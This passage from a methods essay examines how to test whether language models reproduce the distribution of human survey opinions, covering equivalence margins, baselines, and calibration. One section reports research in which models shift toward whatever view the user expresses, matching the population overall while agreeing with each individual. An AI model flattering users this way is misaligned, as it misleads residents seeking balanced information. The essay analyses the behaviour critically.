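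θ can also be interpreted by the size of the survey the model could replace. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, picture a model as a hidden pool of κ real people, one of whom answers each query at random. However many times the model is queried, the result is no better than a survey of κ people. On a question that splits people about evenly, a survey of 25 people is typically off by 10 points and a survey of 100 by 5 points, so someone who would never trust a survey of 25 people has a reason to reject a 10-point margin. To estimate κ, Huang, Wu and Wang take questions that people have already answered, form a confidence interval from k simulated answers to each one, and find how large k can get before the intervals miss the human results too often.

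### When a trivial model passes too

A pass may still show very little. If people split 55 to 45, a coin toss passes a 10-point margin given enough data.

Shao and colleagues found this problem in an archive of GPT-4's predictions for 70 US survey experiments. The predictions covered 156 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions, and the margin was 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, while a rule that always predicts no effect passed on 72. The rule also passed on 42 of the 58 effects where GPT-4 passed.

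Still, GPT-4 appears to have learned something. It passed on 16 effects where the no-effect rule failed, while a model with the same amount of noise that never responds to treatment would have done so on about 1.6. GPT-4 is an old model, but any model can be compared with a trivial baseline in this way. For opinion shares, the baseline could be an even split or the pooled human distribution that Moon and colleagues used. If the baseline passes the same test, a pass doesn't show that the model is any better than the baseline.

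Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the predictions. Shao and colleagues calculated that if a researcher could pick a margin for each effect afterward, the unresponsive model would beat the no-effect rule at some margin on about 49 of the archive's effects, up from 1.6 with a margin set in advance.

### Human yardsticks

When no decision suggests a margin, researchers can base one on how much people differ from each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd? (2025)* does this for labelling tasks. It measures how much agreement changes when a language model replaces one of the human labellers, and sets the margin to a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the usual variation between people. The choice of human comparison matters a great deal because some comparisons measure only noise rather than real differences between people.

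Two random halves of one sample differ only by sampling error, which shrinks as the survey grows. A model whose distance falls within the split-half range has therefore only passed an ordinary test for a difference. If that range is used as the equivalence margin, a poor model can still pass when the survey is small, and a good model can still fail over a trivial difference when the survey is large.

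Public opinion can really change between two survey waves. If a city council is content to use last year's survey, a model is arguably good enough if it is at least as close to this year's residents as last year's residents are. The distance between two neighbouring groups gives a looser limit, since a model meant to represent a city's residents should at least be closer to them than people in the surrounding county are. These distances settle at a fixed value as the samples grow, so they can serve as margins once the researcher allows for the noise in estimating them. The three-sample test that Ribero and colleagues used for machine unlearning makes this kind of comparison directly.

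Retesting the same people also gives a benchmark for how consistent a simulated person's answers should be. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides on 8.1 percent of answers. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, simulated people built by the usual methods switched on 15 to 18 percent. The paper's method, which gives each persona a fixed set of positions that differ from its party's, brought the rate to 7.4 percent.

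They also computed a human floor for the error in correlations between answers by comparing two separate human samples of the same size as those in the model comparison.

| Survey | Human floor | Their method, Qwen3.8-27B | Their method, Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions (online panel) | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Federal spending | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

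The last row has the lowest error in the table, 0.54, but that is about twice its floor, the error two groups of people would show. The 0.98 above it is only 1.4 times its floor, so it is the better result by this measure.

For scores where higher is better, comparing humans with each other gives a ceiling. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions for a survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. They built the simulated respondents from 1,271 people in the 2025 wave and registered the predictions before the 2026 wave began, so the model could not have memorised the answers. They then compared the model's ranking of the questions with that of the 1,161 new respondents, using the agreement between two random halves of those respondents as the ceiling.

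| What the ranking is based on | Two halves of the human sample | Model and one half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The ceiling affects how to interpret the low scores. The model's 0.30 on variance is a real failure, because people's answers rank the questions almost without noise. Its 0.03 on ideology is harder to attribute to the model alone, because two halves of the same survey barely agree. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the model's predicted percentages match the population's. For example, the model predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened their windows in the past day, but 37.5 percent had.

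Comparing a model's combined score with a human ceiling can make the model look better than it is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each of 37 models' questionnaire responses a single score from 0 to 1 covering five properties, including the answer distributions and the correlations between items. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814, close to the 0.825 scored by a held-out group of 53 people. But the real answers of the 100 people whose profiles the models received scored 0.886, and a simple statistical generator with no language model, fitted to the other 163 respondents, scored 0.824.

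### Choosing the configuration afterwards

A researcher who simulates a survey has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and other settings. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures or reasoning efforts, three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

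The table gives Wasserstein distances as fractions of each scale's length, with the range that covers the middle 95 percent of splits or configurations.

| Scale | Two halves of the human sample | Model configurations against people |
|---|---|---|
| Just world | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.36) |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) |

The average configuration was well outside the human range on both scales, but some were inside it. The human range is also generous, since halves of 42 or 43 people are noisier than the full sample of 85 that each configuration was compared with. Researchers who reported only one of the successful configurations could truthfully say that their simulated people were as close to real people as real people are to each other. But a configuration's distance on one scale hardly predicted its distance on the other, with a correlation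 of 0.12 that was not significantly different from zero.

The correlation between the scales varied even more. It was 0.26 among people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the configurations. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest to the human value, at 0.24, but raising only the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

Cummins then repeatedly split the people in half and tested whether each configuration predicted the correlation in one half better than the other half did. On average, 45 percent of configurations did so in a given split. At least one did in 99.7 percent of splits, so a researcher who could choose the configuration after seeing the results could nearly always report a model that predicts better than a human sample.

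Choosing the best-scoring model after seeing the test results also removes an equivalence test's guarantee. The 5 percent error rate applies to a single model chosen without looking at the test data. If all 252 configurations were exactly at the margin, and so should all fail, we would expect about 13 to pass by chance.

The remedy is to choose the configuration using some respondents and test it on others. When Cummins chose the configuration that best reproduced the correlation in one half of the 85 people, its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. About half of that increase came from the human correlation, which rose from 0.165 to 0.357 between the halves, and the rest came from the simulation. In the same exercise on 500 respondents to an election survey, the chosen configuration's agreement with the human pattern of associations fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

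Cummins recommends choosing the intended use, the human benchmark and the criterion before generating any answers, ideally in a public registration, and then reporting results for every reasonable configuration. A registration for a claim of a match should also state the margin. The claim then applies only to the configuration that passed. A model that matches at one temperature and fails at another has not matched in general, and a developer who later changes the prompt has to run the test again.

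## What passing or failing implies for claims of pluralistic alignment

Suppose a developer has built a chatbot to discuss housing policy with a city's residents. The developer registers a margin, tests one fixed configuration on 40 multiple-choice questions against new respondents, and passes. Does it follow that the chatbot is pluralistically aligned with the city? Only if five further premises hold:

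1. The tested prompts stand for the intended use.
2. The reference population is the right one.
3. The representation of the answers captures the views that matter.
4. The test had enough power to find the differences that matter.
5. Matching the population's proportions is the right goal.

A developer can establish the premise about power with statistics alone. No amount of data can establish the premise about the goal.

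### Tested prompts and real conversations

Residents will ask the chatbot things like whether to worry about the flats going up on their street, not multiple-choice questions. The best case for the developer is that a match learned on some questions carries over to others, and there is some evidence for this. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to give each answer letter a probability equal to the share of Americans who chose it. The data were 1,506 Pew survey questions, with 15 percent held back for the final test. The mean Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the unseen ones.

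Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. The distance fell in all but one combination of topics, and most when the topics were related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. However, the remaining distance of 0.13 is more than half of the original, so the model's responses moved closer to the human ones but still didn't match them.

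The improvement also seems limited to multiple-choice questions. Jo generated 100 free-text replies to each of eight open questions, including ones on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no discernible difference between the trained and untrained models. Jo read the replies informally, and the model is tiny by current standards. But the housing developer still has to worry about this gap, because a chatbot could choose multiple-choice answers in the right proportions while its free-text replies stay the same.

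Training a model to match a population can also have side effects. Jo's model did worse on general-knowledge questions in almost all of the topics shown. A second version, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, cut off about one story in three and told jokes without their punchlines. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) trained models on some World Values Survey questions from 12 countries, tested them on others, and reported that the fine-tuning erased variation between cultures.

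The developer can reply that every evaluation uses a sample of prompts. This reply is fair if the prompts are drawn at random from real conversations, because ordinary sampling theory then justifies generalizing to the prompts that weren't sampled. But it is hard to find human answers to compare with the model's. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether response frequencies exist at all for many open-ended queries.

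### When each user hears only their own view

Real prompts also differ from survey questions because users often reveal what they think. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can match a population overall while agreeing with every individual user. Let P(v) be the share of users who express view v, and Q(y | v) the probability that the model then gives view y. Across all users, the model gives view y with probability

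Q(y) = Σᵥ P(v) Q(y | v).

If the model always agrees with the user, Q(y | v) is 1 when y = v and 0 otherwise, so Q(y) = P(y). In a city where 60 percent support a project, the model praises the project to the 60 percent and criticises it to the other 40 percent. The marginal distribution over all users matches the population exactly, even though the conditional distribution, given what a particular user has said, contains no disagreement with that user.

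Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the problem with 198 cases from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 from GPT-4o. On contested questions, both models tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom revised their answers on principled grounds. The experiment was small and both models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is today, but the algebra does not depend on the experiment.

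Part of this problem is an ordinary pooling error. Adding "I support the project" before "Should the city build it?" creates a separate prompt. If people who hear that prompt still answer yes 60 percent of the time, a model that always answers yes is 40 points off, and a test within that prompt would detect the difference. The test misses it only if it leaves out such prompts or pools answers across them. A developer can check by adding a sentence for or against to each tested question and measuring how much the model's answers change. People also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so the fair comparison is with human answers to the same loaded questions.

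The objection extends beyond pooling. A model that splits its answers 60–40 for every user still gives a resident who asks once a single view, with no sign that anyone disagrees. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to mark the limits of the view it gives, point out conflicts between values, and change its position in response to reasons rather than pressure. A test of frequencies doesn't measure any of these.

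### Whose proportions

A model can match a population as a whole and still misrepresent the groups within it. For example, if a model swaps the answers of two equally sized groups, the overall share giving each answer stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) makes the same point about models that rate text in place of people, which may match the aggregate ratings but diverge from those of every group.

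A developer who only wants to forecast a citywide vote can reasonably answer that the groups don't matter. This answer is weak for a claim of pluralism, because pluralism is meant to represent people who differ. But testing every group is impossible, so someone has to decide which groups get their own test. Five characteristics with four levels each define 1,024 groups, which leaves a survey of 1,000 people with about one respondent per group.

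Someone also has to choose the population. The housing chatbot could match current residents, registered voters, or everyone who would live in the city if they could afford it, and these populations probably disagree about new housing. The choice is harder for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open who its target population would be. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates, and adds that opinions in any of them shift over time. A test can show that a model matches the chosen population, but it can't justify that choice.

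### Right answers in the wrong combinations

The premise about representation can fail when a test of style is used as a test of opinion. It can also fail because the test compares answers one question at a time. Suppose half of residents support only rent control and the other half support only looser building rules. A model simulating them supports each policy half the time, independently. It matches the shares on both questions exactly, yet a quarter of its simulated residents support both policies and a quarter support neither. The total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of answer pairs is 0.50. A councillor who used the simulation to look for a popular package would wrongly conclude that some residents support both policies.

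*Beyond Marginal Distributions* measured this kind of structure for ten demographic groups. For each pair of questions, the researchers computed how strongly the groups' average answers rise and fall together, then correlated the human pattern with the model's. They compared two models, Phi-3-mini prompted with personas and OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group.

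| Source of answers | Agreement across question pairs | Agreement across topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Personas | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Two halves of the human survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT was closer to the human shares on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but it was worse on the structure, where both were very poor. Phi-3-mini is small and dated, so current models may not fail as badly. Still, the result shows that better shares do not guarantee better structure.

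This score has a limitation too, because it uses only group averages. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling answers among the members of a group, separately for each question, doesn't change the score. The group averages stay the same, but each respondent's set of answers becomes a random mix of other people's. Human data scrambled this way would score a perfect 1 against the original.

They also adjusted each model's answers, question by question, to match the human distribution in each demographic group, then recomputed their ratio of distances between respondents, which is about 1 for a second human sample. On the World Values Survey, every model's ratio was at least 1.199 before the adjustment and at most 1.150 after it. A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model of answer shares and pairwise correlations fitted to the human answers, had a ratio of 1.041. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė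 use the same kind of baseline, arguing that a language model that can't beat it does no better than the correlations already in the human data.

Conjoint experiments give a similar result. In these experiments, people choose between options that differ in several attributes at once, such as a building's price, height and location. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that models chose each attribute level about as often as people did, but did not consistently reproduce the combinations people chose.

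This matters a great deal for a simulated population, but probably not much for a chatbot that answers one question per conversation, since no user sees a set of answers that should be consistent with each other.

### Power, and differences smaller than the margin

An ordinary test often lacks the power to detect that a minority view is missing, and a model that omits the view can still pass an equivalence test if the minority is smaller than the test's margin. A claim that a model represents minorities therefore requires a test of their specific views.

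### Is matching the right goal?

If the first four premises hold, distributional pluralism requires the chatbot to repeat residents' mistakes as often as residents make them. If 10 percent wrongly believe that tenants lose their lease for reporting mould, the chatbot would tell this to one in ten tenants who ask. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model matching the population expresses harmful views as often as the population does, and suggest limiting it to a window of reasonable answers.

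Limiting what a chatbot may say changes the distribution it should match. Suppose 60 percent of residents support a homeless shelter, 30 percent oppose it politely and 10 percent oppose it with abuse. If the developer blocks the abusive replies and rescales the rest, the chatbot supports the shelter 67 percent of the time. The total variation distance between its replies and the residents' is then 0.10, and opposition has fallen from 40 to 33 percent, although the developer only meant to remove abuse. Replacing the abusive replies with polite opposition would keep opposition at 40 percent. The developer can test against either target but has to choose one before the test. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report what they restrict, who sets the rule, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

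*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for reversing the order of priorities, so that a non-negotiable objective floor comes first and representation second. It accepts that the floor rules out a great many actual human preferences. This approach handles the mould example easily but helps less with the shelter, where people disagree about which arguments fall below the floor. Wu and Bodhwani note that in high-stakes settings the boundary itself may need participatory or institutional justification.

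Ratto and colleagues object that unequal conditions shape the measured distribution of opinions, so copying it can reproduce existing exclusions. For example, tenants who fear eviction may tell a surveyor that they are content, and a model that matches their answers reproduces the effect of that fear. They propose weighting positions by expertise, equity and institutional role as well as by how common they are, and showing users which populations contributed to an answer.

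Such weights are value judgments, as Ratto and colleagues acknowledge. A defender of plain matching can answer that counting everyone equally is also a value judgment, but one that is easy to state and hard to manipulate. In the earlier example of renters and homeowners, equal weights gave 49 percent support for a project, and counting each renter twice raises that to 54 percent. A test with enough data can show which target a model is closer to, but not which target is fairer.

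Matching is also one of several ways to combine opinions. If 5 percent of residents rank a compromise first and nearly everyone would accept it, a distribution-matching model would propose it 5 percent of the time, while a consensus-seeking model would propose it every time. Wu and Bodhwani treat consensus, maximising the welfare of the worst-off, user choice and deliberation as alternatives to matching, each with its own priorities.

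Those who defend distributional matching mostly do so for particular uses. Sorensen and colleagues name simulating populations, piloting and designing surveys, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. The objection about harmful views is much weaker for these uses, because a simulated vaccination campaign in which nobody distrusts vaccines would be useless. Sorensen and colleagues also say that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that people value a representative survey because its statistics approximate the population's, so simulated data should meet the same standard. Their argument supports distributional matching as a goal, but the models in their seven datasets tended to compress real variety into a few simplified types.

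So the premise about the goal is strong for survey research but weak for a chatbot that gives advice. A resident who asks about mould wants the correct answer, and one who asks about the shelter is probably better served by hearing both sides than by hearing one picked at random in proportion to its support.

### Failures that refute less than they seem to

A model can fail because it writes more formally than people do, even if it expresses the same mix of opinions. It can also fail because it meets the standard of Overton pluralism by covering every view in each reply. Suppose 70 percent of residents mention only traffic when asked about a project, 20 percent only rents and 10 percent only green space, while the chatbot mentions all three every time. If each combination of reasons counts as a category, the total variation distance is 1, and a test would reject with a handful of replies.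 The suspected chatbot answers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* would fail for the same reason, since each covered more themes than the other answers.

Steerable pluralism is also compatible with failing the test. A model whose default answers are 20 points off may still answer faithfully when a user asks for the view of renters or of homeowners. Only a separate test for each requested perspective can show whether it does.

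Some uses don't require a model to match the full distribution of human responses. In the instant-noodle study by Moon and colleagues, no model beat the pooled human baseline on the distribution of packs bought, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions correlated with human responses at 0.77 across the experimental conditions. A shop that only wants to know which promotions sell more could find that useful.

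### Matching a population and predicting a person

Claims about how well a model simulates individuals are often based on evidence about populations. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* why this inference fails. Shuffling a model's predictions for one question among the people leaves the distribution unchanged but assigns each prediction to the wrong person.

They measured how well predictions track each person's deviation from the average answer to a question. In four public data sets, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was between 1.8 and 10.8 percent. In all four, the language model scored lower than a method that used no information about the person and simply predicted the other participants' average answer. Human inconsistency explains only part of the low correlations. When about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, 61.2 percent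 of the variance in their deviations was stable.

Fine-tuning one model on human answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but made it worse at telling people apart. The variation it recovered that is specific to a person's answer to a question fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance.

There is a mathematical reason why the two goals conflict. If X is what the model knows about a person and Y is the person's answer, then

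Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The prediction with the smallest squared error is E[Y | X], the average answer of people with that profile. Its variance is only the first term, so the best predictions vary less than people's answers do. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found this pattern in the attitudes of 10,935 Europeans towards AI. The random forest in the table is a conventional prediction method trained on other respondents' answers.

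| Measure | Random forest | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error per person | 0.246 | 0.292 | 0.364 |
| Spread as a share of human spread | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Wasserstein distance from people | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.119 |

Of the three models, GPT-4.1 mini matches the population best but predicts individuals worst. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a synthetic sample for its intended use, and they decline to combine the measures into one score.

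### Replacing human subjects

A model used to simulate an experiment must also reproduce the change between conditions. Suppose a message raises people's support for a project from 50 to 55 percent. One model gives 50 percent with and without the message, and another gives 40 percent without it and 45 percent with it. The first model is closer to the human distribution in both conditions but misses the effect, which the second reproduces exactly.

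In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether more realistic simulated answers give more accurate estimates of treatment effects, with data from 59,508 participants in 62 countries and three language models. Realism was only weakly correlated with accuracy, and choosing models, prompts or target populations for realism could make the estimates less accurate.

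*This human study did not involve human subjects* sets out two conditions for using model answers as a direct substitute for human ones. The model must not have seen the studied scenarios, or the ones the researcher wants to generalise to, in training. Its errors must also not change the averages the analysis depends on, as they would if they varied with something the researcher is studying, such as political affiliation. High accuracy isn't enough. In a simulation the paper cites, labels that were 90 percent accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30 percent, and nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

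The paper favors statistical calibration, which uses some human answers to correct the model's. The simplest version takes the model's average prediction for a large group and subtracts its average error (prediction minus actual answer) among people who were also surveyed. Suppose the model predicts 70 percent support among 10,000 residents, and among 400 surveyed residents it predicts 68 percent when 58 percent say yes. The average error is 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 10 = 60 percent.

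Calibration makes clear how little a population match can be worth. With many predictions, the variance of the corrected estimate is about Var(Y − Ŷ)/n, where Ŷ is the prediction and n the number of people surveyed. Shuffled predictions match the population perfectly but are unrelated to each person's answer, so Var(Y − Ŷ) is twice the variance of Y. The researcher would do better to ignore the model and average the 400 human answers. (More refined versions avoid this loss by giving poor predictions less weight.)

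A researcher with no human answers to the new question can use the procedure with which Huang and colleagues estimate how many people a model is worth, because it also gives a confidence interval for the human average. If 40 percent of people and 60 percent of a model's answers are yes, an ordinary 95 percent interval from 1,000 simulated answers runs from about 57 to 63 percent. It is precise and wrong. An interval from 10 answers would run from about 30 to 90 percent, which is vague but includes the truth. Their method chooses the number of simulated answers, k, from similar questions that people have already answered:

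1. For each of these calibration questions, form an interval from k simulated answers, ȳ ± z s √(C/k). Here ȳ is the simulated average, s its standard deviation, z the usual normal cut-off, and C a constant above 1 that widens the interval.
2. Compute the share of questions whose observed human average falls outside the interval.
3. Find the largest k for which this share is at most α/2, at that k and at every smaller one.
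4. Generate k answers to the new question and report the interval they give.

For 90 percent intervals and 100 calibration questions, at most 5 intervals may miss the observed human average. The limit is α/2 (5 percent) rather than α (10 percent) because the observed average comes from a sample. When an interval misses the true average, the observed average falls even further outside it about half the time, so the observed misses could be as few as half of the true ones.

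The method remains valid even when the model matches people poorly, because a poor model gets a small k and a wide interval. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one, and only if the new question resembles the old ones. It does not cover a developer who calibrates on questions about parks and then asks about a homeless shelter.

The table lists the strongest claim that each result supports, assuming valid sampling and choices fixed in advance.

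| Test outcome | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| An ordinary test does not reject equality | The study did not detect a difference; a match remains unproven |
| An ordinary test rejects equality | The distributions differ in the chosen representation, possibly by a trivial amount |
| An equivalence test passes on pooled answers | The overall shares agree within the margin, though groups or questions may not |
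| Equivalence tests pass for every question and named group | The model is distributionally pluralistic on those questions for those groups, within the margin |
| An equivalence test passes on whole sets of answers | Simulated respondents combine answers to that questionnaire about as people do |
| Equivalence tests pass on a random sample of real prompts, including prompts that state a view | The model is distributionally pluralistic in that use, within the margin |
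| A test shows a difference in stance larger than the margin | The model is not distributionally pluralistic there, but may be Overton-pluralistic or steerable |
| A test shows a difference in style alone | The model writes differently from people |
| Predictions track individuals' deviations from the average answer | The model carries some information about those individuals on those questions |
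| Simulated effects agree with human effects across many experiments | The model can help choose which similar experiments to run with people |
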